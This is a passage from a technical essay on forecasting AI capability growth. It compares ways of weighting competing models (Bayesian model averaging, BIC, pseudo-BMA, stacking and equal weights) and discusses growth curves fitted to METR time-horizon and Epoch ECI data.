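| 10× | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most favorable combination crosses the threshold, and it probably overstates r, because research effort has been growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. But spreading the gain evenly over 16 points may understate the loop's current strength. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, e would be 17%, above the threshold.

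Crossing it once wouldn't guarantee a lasting acceleration. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. Total efficiency less than doubles, because the other stage still costs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also warn that AI could accelerate at tasks with easily checked answers, including optimizing algorithms, without a similar acceleration in other work.

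### From separate models to a usable list

These three models can't be averaged directly because they produce different outputs. Whitfill and colleagues forecast the time horizon, GATE forecasts automation and output, and the elasticity model gives a condition for acceleration without a date. The forecaster has to choose one quantity and date, such as the highest ECI score on 1 January 2028, and get a probability distribution for it from every candidate. GATE's path of effective compute would have to be converted into ECI points, and the elasticity model would need starting values and a year-by-year simulation. Each model's forecast should include the uncertainty from its conversion. If the conversion is mostly guesswork, it is better to report the model separately.

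The list also needs plausible ways for progress to slow down or speed up. Steel (2017), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, describes how economists studying national development reached conflicting conclusions because they compared too few models. Some concluded that the quality of institutions was the only robust cause, and others that trade dominated. Later studies that averaged over many more models found that geography, trade and institutions all mattered. An AI forecaster who lists only exponential and superexponential curves has likewise ruled out a slowdown before looking at the data. Compute limits, diminishing returns, data shortages and research feedback each deserve a candidate model if they could plausibly take effect before the forecast date.

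Near-copies of a model cause a different problem. In the earlier example, a straight line at 170 and an upward-bending curve at 176 averaged to 173, with a combined standard deviation of 4.2. Suppose the forecaster adds two more upward-bending curves, whose start dates differ by a month and which also predict 176. With equal weights on all four models, the forecast rises to 174.5 and the standard deviation falls to 4.0. The forecaster has become more optimistic and more confident without learning anything. Weighting by fit won't correct this, because the three curves fit equally well. A simple remedy is to divide the prior probability between families of models first, then among the models in each family. Giving the line one half and each curve one sixth restores the original forecast.

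Two models count as copies if they make the same forecast for the same reason, and agreement about the past is not enough. The compute-slowdown model matches a plain exponential as long as compute grows steadily but diverges from it once that growth slows, so both belong on the list. Past horizons can't determine how to divide weight between them, so the weights have to be based on evidence about future compute, such as chip supply and company budgets.

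Sometimes one flexible model can replace several rigid ones. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, prefer this approach in principle but note that it can take considerable effort. For example, Whitfill and colleagues' curve with diminishing returns becomes their straight line when one parameter is zero, so estimating that parameter avoids counting similar curves separately.

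### Whether any candidate could be true

Statisticians classify lists of models by how they relate to the process that produced the data. Yao and colleagues call a list closed if one of its models is the true process, even though nobody knows which. A list is complete if the forecaster has a true model in mind but leaves it off for convenience, perhaps because it is too hard to compute. It is open if the true model isn't on the list and nobody can write it down. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) points out that the boundary between complete and open is unsettled.

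An optional feature of GATE shows how convenient a closed list is. Its planner is initially unsure how far automation will go and considers several curves that are identical up to some point. One continues to full automation and the others level off. The planner drops each curve when it no longer fits the data, and always ends up with the right one if compute grows far enough, because Epoch requires the true curve to be on the list.

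Forecasters of real AI progress can't assume that the true model is on their list, so the list is open. Nobody thinks that a straight line through ECI scores, or a single index of effective compute, is literally how AI progress works. But Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by its probability given the data, assumes a closed list, one that includes the true model. According to *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking and Posterior Predictive Checking* (2024), the standard software generally makes the same assumption by default.

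Suppose two models are both wrong, but one gives each new observation a probability 10% higher on average. Starting from equal weights, the better model has odds of about 3.5 to 1 after 13 observations, or a weight of 78%. After 100 observations the odds are almost 14,000 to 1, so the other model has practically no weight, even if a mixture of the two would predict better than either alone. The 78% only compares the better model with the other one on the list, and isn't the probability that it is true.

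With an open list, it makes more sense to ask which combination of models predicts best. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) describes cross-validation as a widely used way to find out. The forecaster hides some of the data, fits the models to the rest, and checks how well they predict the hidden data.

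## Calculating weights for competing models

Cross-validation is one of several ways to weight models, and the choice of method can change a forecast a great deal. For example, suppose a forecaster fits three curves to the time horizons of 60 AI systems. At the target date, the exponential curve predicts a horizon of 64 hours, the superexponential curve 256 hours, and the logistic curve, which levels off, 16 hours. Horizons grow by doubling, so the forecaster averages doublings instead of hours. The three forecasts are 6, 8 and 4 doublings from one hour, each with a standard deviation of half a doubling.

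### Bayesian model averaging and BIC

BMA starts from a prior probability for each model and updates it with the data:

w_i = p(M_i) × p(y | M_i) / Σ_j p(M_j) × p(y | M_j)

Here p(M_i) is the prior probability of model i, y is the data, and p(y | M_i) is the marginal likelihood:

p(y | M_i) = ∫ p(y | θ, M_i) × p(θ | M_i) dθ

θ stands for the model's parameters, such as a curve's starting level and slope. The integral averages the model's fit over every parameter value the prior allows, including values that fit badly. It is often hard to calculate, so many forecasters use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which needs only the best fit:

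BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

p(y | M_i) ≈ exp(−BIC_i / 2)

L is the highest likelihood the model can reach, k is its number of parameters and n is the number of data points. A lower BIC is better, and only differences in BIC between models matter.

In the example, the exponential, superexponential and logistic curves have BICs of 100, 98 and 104. With 60 data points, each extra parameter adds ln(60), or about 4.1 points, to a curve's BIC. If the superexponential curve has one more parameter than the exponential, its better fit must lower its BIC by 6.1 points to leave it 2 points below the exponential's. The logistic curve also has an extra parameter, its ceiling, which hardly improves the fit. To calculate the weights, the forecaster subtracts the lowest BIC from each curve's BIC, halves the difference, exponentiates the negative of the result and multiplies by the curve's prior. The forecaster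 then divides each product by the sum of all three.

| Curve | BIC | exp(−(BIC − 98) / 2) | Weight with equal priors | Weight with priors of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 100 | 0.368 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Superexponential | 98 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Logistic | 104 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The data favor the superexponential curve over the exponential by 2.7 to 1. This is weak evidence, and a forecaster who initially thought the exponential was three times as likely would still think it slightly more likely.

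Even 2.7 to 1 may be too strong, because BIC assumes that the data points are independent, while METR's time horizons share errors. If the 60 systems carry only as much information as 30 independent ones, the superexponential curve's better fit lowers its BIC by 3.0 points instead of 6.1, but the penalty for its extra parameter adds 3.4, so the exponential gets slightly more weight.

The weights determine both the combined forecast and its uncertainty:

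mean = Σ w_i × μ_i

variance = Σ w_i × σ_i² + Σ w_i × (μ_i − mean)²

where μ_i is model i's forecast and σ_i its standard deviation. With equal priors, the mean is 7.34 doublings, or 162 hours. The variance within the models is 0.5², or 0.25. The variance between them is

0.26 × (6 − 7.34)² + 0.71 × (8 − 7.34)² + 0.04 × (4 − 7.34)² = 1.16

using unrounded weights. The total is 1.41, of which 82% lies between the models. More precise parameter estimates would therefore help very little. If each curve's own uncertainty disappeared completely, the combined standard deviation would only fall from 1.19 doublings to 1.08. The logistic curve accounts for a third of the between-model variance despite its tiny weight, because its forecast is so far from the others.

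A mean of 162 hours falls between the two leading forecasts, so the probability of reaching a milestone is more informative. The chance that the horizon is at least 160 hours, or four working weeks, is 64% with equal priors and 43% with the priors that favor the exponential.

### What a vague prior costs

Those calculations used priors on the models, but BMA also depends on the prior for each model's parameters. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter whose value probably lies between −1 and 1. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 is already almost flat over that range, so widening it to 100 or 1,000 barely affects the parameter's estimate. Yet the change divides the model's probability by about 10 or 100.

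This happens because the marginal likelihood is an average over the prior. Suppose the data suggest that each doubling of the time horizon takes 5% to 15% less time than the one before. A prior spread evenly from 0% to 20% puts half its probability in that range. A vaguer prior, spread evenly from each doubling taking no time to it taking twice as long as the last, puts only 5% there. The fitted curve is nearly the same under both priors, but the marginal likelihood is a tenth as large under the second.

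If the BICs in the example correspond to the narrower prior and the models have equal priors, switching to the wider prior cuts the superexponential curve's weight from 0.71 to 0.19. The exponential's weight rises to 0.71, and the chance of a four-week horizon falls from 64% to 18%, even though the forecast from each of the three curves is unchanged. A forecaster who chose the wide prior to be cautious has in effect lowered the probability of acceleration. Priors on parameters that all the models share, such as the starting level, affect the weights less because widening the same prior in every model lowers all the marginal likelihoods by a similar factor.

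Although BIC leaves out the prior, using it roughly amounts to assuming a prior that carries as much information as one data point. That prior may be much vaguer than the forecaster's beliefs.

Priors that look reasonable individually can also be unreasonable together. In *To select or not to select*, Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026) point out that if every coefficient in a regression gets its own independent prior, the range of plausible outcomes under the model grows with each variable. With 20 standardized variables and a standard deviation of 1 for each coefficient, the predicted signal has a standard deviation of about 4.5 before the model is fitted to any data. They recommend priors that keep this range stable as the model grows. In their experiments, large models with such priors usually predicted about as well as, or better than, smaller models chosen by a selection method. A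 forecaster of AI progress can check for this problem by drawing parameters from the prior and plotting the resulting curves. If many curves put the 2028 time horizon at two seconds or a million years, the prior is too vague.

### Why BMA settles on one model

BMA is the best method when one of the candidates is true and the priors are right. But as the earlier example of two wrong models showed, with enough data it puts nearly all the weight on one model even when none is true. The reason is visible in the odds between two models:

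ln(w₁ / w₂) = ln(prior odds) + Σ_t ln[ p₁(y_t | earlier data) / p₂(y_t | earlier data) ]

The prior odds enter the sum only once, but every new observation adds a term, so a model with even a slight average advantage per observation eventually gets nearly all the weight.

Yao and colleagues demonstrated this with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and eight candidate models with means of 1 to 8, all with a standard deviation of 1. The model with mean 3 is closest, and each observation adds 0.1 on average to its log odds against the model with mean 4. After 50 observations the odds are about 150 to 1, and after 100 about 22,000 to 1. But putting 60% of the weight on 3 and 40% on 4 would get the mean exactly right and predict better than either model alone.

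Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, explains why this happens to every method that scores models separately and then exponentiates the scores. Such weights maximize

Σ w_i × S_i − Σ w_i × ln(w_i / prior_i)

where S_i is the total log score of model i. The first term averages the models' separate scores, so it is highest when the best model gets all the weight. The second term keeps the weights near the priors, but the first grows with the amount of data and eventually overwhelms it. Neither term measures how well the mixture predicts.

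Bayesian model averaging (BMA) can favor one model heavily even with little data. Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization Using a Gibbs Posterior*, drew data from a distribution with two peaks and used BMA to weight six single-peaked models. In their example with only ten observations, one model received nearly all the weight.

In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found the same thing with real data. They had a language model write 250 statistical programs for each of three tasks: predicting US counties' yearly losses from wildfires, from inland floods and from hurricanes. Each task had 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing. BMA gave one program a weight of at least 0.998 in every task. Stacking, which chooses weights by how well the combination predicts, split the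 weight mainly between two programs, even though the version they used penalized departures from the BMA weights.

BMA and stacking predicted about equally well. The log scores on the test counties, where higher is better, were −5.98 for BMA and −6.00 for stacking on hurricanes, −177.92 and −177.90 on wildfires, and identical on floods. Ten counties per task are too few to rank the methods, but the results show that a BMA weight of nearly 1 doesn't prove that the alternatives predict worse. For hurricanes, the program with the most weight under BMA was not among the top three under stacking.

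### Weights from held-out predictions

Instead of the marginal likelihood, a forecaster can use scores from cross-validation. In the leave-one-out version, the forecaster hides one AI system and records the probability density that the refitted model gives to the missing result. After repeating this for every system, the forecaster adds up the logarithms:

score_i = Σ_t ln p(y_t | all data except y_t, M_i)

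The simplest way to turn the scores into weights is to exponentiate them:

w_i = exp(score_i) / Σ_j exp(score_j)

Statisticians call this pseudo-BMA. A vague prior does little harm here because each model is fitted to nearly all the data before making its prediction.

In the example, suppose all three curves predict 48 of the 60 systems equally well. For each of six early systems, the exponential curve gives the missing result 1.5 times the density that the superexponential does, and the logistic gives it 1.2 times. For each of the six recent systems, both give it 0.6 times the superexponential's density. Relative to the superexponential's total, the exponential's is 1.5⁶ × 0.6⁶, or 0.53, and the logistic's is 1.2⁶ × 0.6⁶, or 0.14. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.32 for the exponential, 0.60 for the superexponential and 0.08 for the logistic.

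These weights depend on just 12 systems, and without two of the recent ones the exponential would have the largest weight. A variant called pseudo-BMA+ accounts for this sensitivity. It repeatedly assigns random weights to the systems, recalculates the model weights each time and averages the results. This usually moves the model weights away from 0 and 1. But both variants exponentiate total scores, so they too tend to give one model nearly all the weight as data accumulate.

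Stacking scores the combination directly. It chooses the weights that maximize

Σ_t ln[ Σ_i w_i × p(y_t | all data except y_t, M_i) ]

with no weight below zero and a total of one. The logistic curve gets nothing in the example, because on every system the exponential predicts at least as well. If the exponential has weight w and the superexponential the rest, the combination's density relative to the superexponential's is 1 + 0.5w on each early system and 1 − 0.4w on each recent one. The product of these is 1 + 0.1w − 0.2w², which is highest at w = 0.25. Stacking therefore gives 0.25 to the exponential and 0.75 to the superexponential.

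These weights measure how much each model adds to the combined prediction, not the probability that the model is true. The logistic curve got a weight of zero because it added nothing to predictions of past systems, which does not rule out a plateau. Stacking is also less sensitive than BMA to near-copies of a model. When Yao and colleagues added more and more copies of the model with mean 4 to their list, BMA shifted weight towards it and predicted worse, while stacking's predictions hardly changed.

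| Method | Exponential | Superexponential | Logistic | Mean forecast | Chance of at least 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIC, equal priors | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 162 hours | 64% |
| BIC, priors of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 118 hours | 43% |
| Equal priors, vague prior on acceleration | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 73 hours | 18% |
| Pseudo-BMA | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 131 hours | 55% |
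| Stacking | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 181 hours | 69% |
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 64 hours | 31% |

These rows differ by much more than the evidence justifies. Riha and colleagues note that two models may be indistinguishable if their leave-one-out scores differ by 4 or less. In the example, the exponential scores 0.6 below the superexponential, and the logistic scores 2.0 below it. Riha and colleagues also simulated a choice between a model with one explanatory variable and a model with none, using 20 or 100 data points. Most ways of selecting or averaging the two came within 4 points of the better model. When the variable's effect was real but small, leaving it out gave better predictions.

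Stacking is the natural choice when every candidate is wrong and there is plenty of data. In one simulation by Yao and colleagues, the outcome depended on 15 variables but each candidate model contained only one. Stacking predicted best at nearly every sample size from 5 to 200. In another simulation, the candidates contained the first variable, the first two, and so on up to all 15, so the largest had the true form. With enough data, stacking and pseudo-BMA gave that model all the weight. BMA did not, because of the wide default priors on the parameters, so it can work poorly even when the true model is on the list.

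Stacking can be unstable with little data. Yao and colleagues found that leave-one-out scores were poor estimates of real accuracy when there were fewer than five data points per parameter. A straight line has three parameters, counting the scatter around it, so it would need 15 data points, and Epoch AI's line through reasoning models had 13.

Results conflict on how badly stacking performs in small samples. Vassend repeated the simulation with one variable per model and found that pseudo-BMA+ beat stacking below 100 data points. This contradicted the original result, and Vassend could not find out why. In a separate experiment, Vassend averaged ten randomly built regressions and repeated the test 1,000 times. Weighting the models by exponentiated scores worked much better than stacking in very small samples and worse in large ones.

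Vassend's own method combines the two approaches. It fits the mixture to the data as stacking does, but penalizes models whose fit to known data exceeds their accuracy on held-out data. On 12 public data sets, most of them medical, it had the best log score on nine. Its average score was 0.337 (lower is better), compared with 0.341 for stacking and 0.344 for exponentiated weights. Vassend writes that exponentiated weights beat every form of stacking on the four smallest data sets, but the published scores show this only for the smallest two, with 65 and 99 observations.

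Another weakness of leave-one-out for forecasting is that it predicts earlier systems from curves fitted partly to later ones, which is easier than predicting the future. Expanding-window validation avoids this by scoring each curve only on data later than the data used to fit it.

The names of these methods also vary. Lawler and Shaby (2026), in *Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities using a geometric representation*, recommend BMA over picking a single model when extreme events are too rare to check any model properly. But they calculate pseudo-BMA, pseudo-BMA+ and stacking weights, and describe all three as variations of BMA. Readers of a forecast described as using BMA should therefore check which formula produced the weights.

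### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Equal weights give each of the three curves a third of the total, whatever the data. BMA with equal priors differs because it still updates the weights on the data. Simple averages often predict better than averages with carefully estimated weights, even though they ignore evidence about which model is better. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), the economists Stock and Watson named this puzzle in 2004. Steel reports that the best weighting schemes in Stock and Watson's comparison often adapted little or not at all to the data.

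The usual explanation is that estimating weights adds an error of its own. Suppose two forecasts have independent errors with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.1. The weight on the first that minimizes the variance of the combined error is

w = 1.1² / (1.0² + 1.1²) = 0.55

With that weight the variance is 0.548, and with equal weights it is 0.553, less than 1% higher. But the forecaster doesn't know the true standard deviations. With 12 past errors from each forecast, the estimated weight is typically off by about 0.14, which raises the variance by about 8% on average. In this case, estimated weights do better than equal ones only after about 110 past errors from each forecast. A forecaster who predicts AI capabilities three years ahead will never have that many, because each result takes three years to arrive.

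Equal weights are optimal when all the forecasts have the same error variance and every pair of errors has the same correlation. Even when these conditions hold only approximately, the gain from better weights is often too small to make up for the error in estimating them, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends the argument to forecasts that are probability distributions. If all the forecasts perform equally well on average, the best fixed weights maximize the disagreement among them, and under a further condition these weights are equal. The paper calls equal performance "arguably a plausible default" when a forecaster is unsure which forecast is better.

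Sudden changes are another reason to use equal weights, because weights that suited the past may not suit what follows. A forecaster who estimated weights in mid-2024 would have favored the curves that best matched the slow progress of non-reasoning models, just before the pace changed.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that forecasters can't use standard tests of forecast accuracy to determine whether a combination with estimated weights is better than one with equal weights. Both combinations use the same models, and the variability in those models can hide even large differences that come from the weights.

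Equal weights are less accurate than calculated weights when forecasters get frequent feedback and some forecasts are consistently better. Wadsworth and Niemi combined weekly one-week-ahead forecasts of flu hospitalizations in 53 regions for the 2023–24 US season. Of the four methods they compared, their version of stacking was the most accurate in 31 regions and BMA in 17. Equal weights were not the most accurate in any region and were the least accurate in 36. The calculated weights could adapt because a new result arrived every week.

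Forecasters can compromise between the two extremes. Wadsworth and Niemi's method includes a prior on the weights, which can pull them towards equality. In 3,000 simulated disease outbreaks, a version with a strong pull had the best average score in most weeks, although versions with less pull did better in the typical outbreak. The pull mainly protected against occasional very bad forecasts.

A simple way to get a similar effect is to average each model's stacking weight with the weight it would have if all models counted equally. In the three-curve example, this gives 0.29 to the exponential, 0.54 to the superexponential and 0.17 to the logistic, whose plateau had no weight under stacking. The mean forecast is then 108 hours, and the chance of a four-week horizon is about 50%.

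## Which growth curves the AI data support

Three analyses published between February and April 2026 fitted competing growth curves to real AI data. They reached different conclusions, partly because they tried different curves and scored them differently.

### The formulas

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, listed here from slowest to fastest growth. In the formulas, y is the capability measure, t is time in years since the first data point, and the other symbols are parameters fitted to the data. For the time horizon, y is its natural logarithm, so a straight line means the horizon grows exponentially.

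| Curve | Formula | What it means for the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant doubling time |
| Reasoning split | One line for non-reasoning models, another for reasoning models | Two doubling times, with a jump between the lines |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line that changes slope at one date | Doubling time changes at most once |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c × ln t) | Doubling time shortens slowly |
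| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Growth rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | Same as a quadratic when p is 2 |
| Exponential | y = a + b × e^(ct) | Growth rate itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Horizon becomes infinite at date t₀ |

The doubling time at any date is ln 2 divided by the slope of y. If y rises in a straight line by 1.4 a year, the horizon keeps doubling every 5.9 months. Adding 0.3t² to that line leaves the initial doubling time unchanged but shortens it to 3.2 months after two years and 2.2 months after four.

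None of these eight curves levels off. Epoch required c to be at least zero and p to be above one, so only the two curves with a break could show a slowdown. A forecaster who wants to test for a plateau needs an S-shaped curve, such as

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁t + δ₂)))

where h is the horizon itself, not its logarithm, and γ is the ceiling. Growth in h is fastest at the inflection point, where the curve has reached exactly half its ceiling.

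### Four curves through METR's tasks

METR calculates a horizon for each AI system and then draws a trend line through the horizons. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, did both steps in one model, so that uncertainty about each system carries over into the trend. The model comes from educational testing, where statisticians estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together:

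P(system i solves task j) = σ(a_j × (θ_i − d_j))

d_j = c₀ + c₁ × ln(human time for task j) + deviation of task j

θ_i = f(release date of system i) + deviation of system i

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, θ is a system's ability, d is a task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. The deviations allow tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and systems released on the same day to differ in ability. Difficulty varied a lot among tasks of the same length. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

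Moss tried a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve as the shape of f, and kept everything else the same. The data ran to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The four leave-one-out scores differed by at most about 6 points. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability of success and the result, was 0.067 for every shape, but the forecasts differed much more.

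| Shape of f | 50% horizon reaches one month | 95% interval | 50% horizon reaches 125 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| S-curve | Almost never | – | Almost never | – |

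Getting from one month to 125 years requires about 10.6 doublings. These take 46 months on the straight line, at a steady 4.3 months per doubling, but only 25 months on the quadratic. Moss took the 125-year target from the AI Futures Model, which uses it for an automated coder.

The power law could have fitted growth slower than exponential, but its fitted exponent favored growth faster than exponential. That doesn't rule out a slowdown, since the S-curve fitted about as well. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The data hardly moved the estimate of that date from the prior, so a date forecast from such a curve mostly reflects the prior.

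Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. A statistician who works with METR disputed this, replying that a similar Bayesian model had given 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He or she suggested that Moss had treated errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. The dispute affects forecast dates less than the choice of curve does. Moss's correction delays the 125-year horizon at 80% success by 20 months on the straight line and 10 months on the quadratic, whereas switching from the quadratic to the straight line delays it by almost three years.

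### Why a six-point gap is weak evidence

Exponentiating a 6-point gap gives odds of e⁶, or about 400 to 1. In a choice between two curves, the leader would get 99.75% of the weight. But the gap is the sum of many small differences, some of which favor each curve, and its standard error is

SE = √(n × variance of the individual differences)

where n is the number of observations. Suppose the standard error is 5 points. Two standard errors either side of 6 gives a range from −4 to 16, so the odds could be anywhere from 55 to 1 against the leading curve to almost 9 million to 1 in its favor. The chance that the trailing curve actually predicts better is about 12%, not 0.25%.

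The weights matter because the forecasts are far apart. With equal weights on the straight line and the quadratic, the combined forecast reaches the 125-year horizon in spring 2031. With weights of 400 to 1, the combined date would be practically the same as the date from the more heavily weighted curve, either December 2029 or July 2032.

Even a correctly calculated standard error can be too small if the observations aren't independent. METR runs each system several times on each task. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if these runs were independent, about 60% of system-task pairs would have all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%, so the repeated runs add much less information than the same number of independent runs would.

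The bigger problem is that the score is a very weak test of how ability grows over time. Leave-one-out scoring of this kind of model normally hides one task result at a time. The system's results on the other 200 or so tasks still show how able it is, so the model can predict the hidden result well whatever the shape of f. This also explains the identical Brier scores, which show that the model describes the relation between ability and success well. To test how ability grows, a forecaster has to hide whole systems, preferably the latest ones.

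Tomas Korenblit, a data science student who replied to Moss's post, added a model of the errors in human times and tried a line with one break. The break fell in early 2024, and the slope of ability rose there from 0.41 to 3.14. Stacking gave this curve 64% of the weight and the unbroken line the rest. Korenblit called the result a lean, not a clear win, because the two fitted almost equally well. Stacking weights aren't probabilities, and two curves with nearly equal predictions can split the weight in almost any proportion. The nearly eightfold increase in slope is also far larger than other analyses have found, which suggests that the data before the break don't determine the first slope very well.

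By contrast, the same data clearly favored one of the three distributions Korenblit compared for the errors in human times, which beat the next best by 67 points. METR has timed many human attempts, so there is plenty of data on how those times vary, but only a few dozen AI systems are available for estimating the shape of a trend.

### Epoch's six-month forecasts

Epoch AI hid whole systems. It fitted each of its eight curves to the data up to some date, predicted the later releases, moved the date forward by one release and repeated. It scored each curve by its root mean square error:

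RMSE = √(average of (prediction − result)²)

Epoch calculated this error for several distances, from the next release to a year ahead, but chose six months as its main test before looking at the results.

It ran the test on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of math benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. It also prepared each data set in four ways, including one with only record-setting systems and another with all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

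The reasoning split predicted best on the first three measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch suggests that WeirdML shows no acceleration because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't trained for. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a real change of pace could easily have gone unnoticed. The three measures on which progress accelerated consist mostly of programming and math, where a computer can check the answers, and progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

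The split won narrowly. Several curves that bend upward also predicted well on individual measures, and Epoch concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. To check how stable the rankings were, Epoch dropped one release at a time and counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. With 20 or fewer releases, one such trial is enough. Epoch describes this method as approximate, not a formal statistical test.

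The test periods also overlap. Epoch's first forecasts start in June 2024 for the ECI and in January 2024 for the time horizon. The time from those dates to April 2026 contains only three or four separate half-years, however many releases fall within them. A curve that happened to fit one unusual half-year would gain a large advantage.

### Whether hindsight helped the winner

Nobody outside the AI companies could have split models into reasoning and non-reasoning in early 2024. Epoch added this split to the list after reasoning models had appeared and their scores had jumped, so the backtest may not have been fair.

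In a calculation with the ECI, knowing that reasoning models form a separate group removes about two thirds of the error in a six-month forecast, even if the forecaster doesn't know that this group improves faster. In mid-December 2024, the trend line for non-reasoning models stood at about 134, and o1 scored 142.7. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the frontier would have reached 149.7 six months later. Extending the non-reasoning line at 6 points a year gives 137, an error of 12.7 points. A forecaster who knew that o1 had started a separate series, but didn't know its slope, could have started from o1's score and reused the old slope. That forecast would have been 145.7, an error of 4 points.

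A forecaster could have known this only after o1 came out. The earliest test windows for the ECI and the time horizon contain no reasoning models, so they have no data for fitting the second line, and Epoch doesn't explain what the split predicted in those windows. The math index is a fairer test. Its first window ends in September 2024, the month OpenAI released o1-preview, and it shows the acceleration too.

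The piecewise curve uses no labels, so any break has to be estimated from the data available at the time. A break shows up in the fit only after several releases have followed the new slope, and by then some of the curve's forecasts have already been bad. The split's advantage over the piecewise curve therefore comes partly from hindsight. A forecaster using the split today would have the same difficulty with the next break, because nobody has yet labeled the models that will come after it.

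Choosing the date of a break from the data causes a similar problem. The usual check is the Chow test, which compares the squared errors around one line (RSS₁) with those around two separate lines (RSS₂):

F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / 2] / [RSS₂ / (n − 4)]

With 13 releases, a break that halves the squared error gives an F of 4.5. That is just above 4.26, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, but that threshold is valid only if the forecaster chose the break date in advance. Someone who tries every date and keeps the largest F will exceed it by chance more than 5% of the time.

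*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems judge research experiments, shows how searching for a break in the trend affects a forecast. The paper tests every release date with at least three models on each side and finds a break in December 2025. Holding that date fixed, it estimates a doubling time of between 2.3 and 4.8 months since the break. Its main result is a wider interval, because it searches for the break date again each time it resamples the data. Forecasters who report a break should also repeat the search in each resample.

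Epoch's split depends less on this kind of search, because its date comes from a known change in how companies trained their models. But the "reasoning" label may also cover other changes, since Epoch notes that companies began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the April 2024 date in Epoch's other analysis of the ECI falls months before o1. Korenblit's break also came before o1.

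A backtest can also be unfair in the other direction. Ho and colleagues tested a straight-line forecast that started in October 2024, and it predicted badly. They deliberately chose a start date close to the worst possible, since every later record came from a reasoning model. The straight line would have looked much better in a test that started a year later.

The split also assumes that reasoning models have improved at one steady pace, which may no longer be true. METR estimates that Anthropic has advanced about twice as fast since October 2025, which suggests a second break. But METR also warned that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On the public ECI, a single line through the reasoning models still came within about a point of GPT-6 Astra's score. The evidence for a second break therefore comes mainly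 from one company, and outsiders can't check much of it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### The plateau that didn't arrive

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to 15 record-setting systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and put its inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

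They didn't state the ceiling, but we can estimate it roughly from the inflection point. OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks earlier, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. If the curve passed close to o3 and was still rising, it had reached around two hours at the inflection point, which puts the ceiling at roughly four hours.

The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But the S-curve was fitted to minimize this error, whereas METR minimized errors in the logarithm of the horizon. This matters because squared errors in minutes give almost all the influence to the newest systems. A 50% error on a 4-minute horizon adds 4 to the total, while a 10% error on a 160-minute horizon adds 256.

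Another of their results shows how little the comparison means. They also fitted a model in which a system's horizon is the product of a base ability and a reasoning ability:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The reasoning term applies only to systems trained to reason. When both abilities grew exponentially, the model's mean squared error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's exponential. The model reduces to METR's exponential when γ₂ is zero, so it could have done practically as well. It did worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to success on individual tasks rather than to the horizons used for scoring. They call the comparison unfair and note that all their scores come from data used in the fitting.

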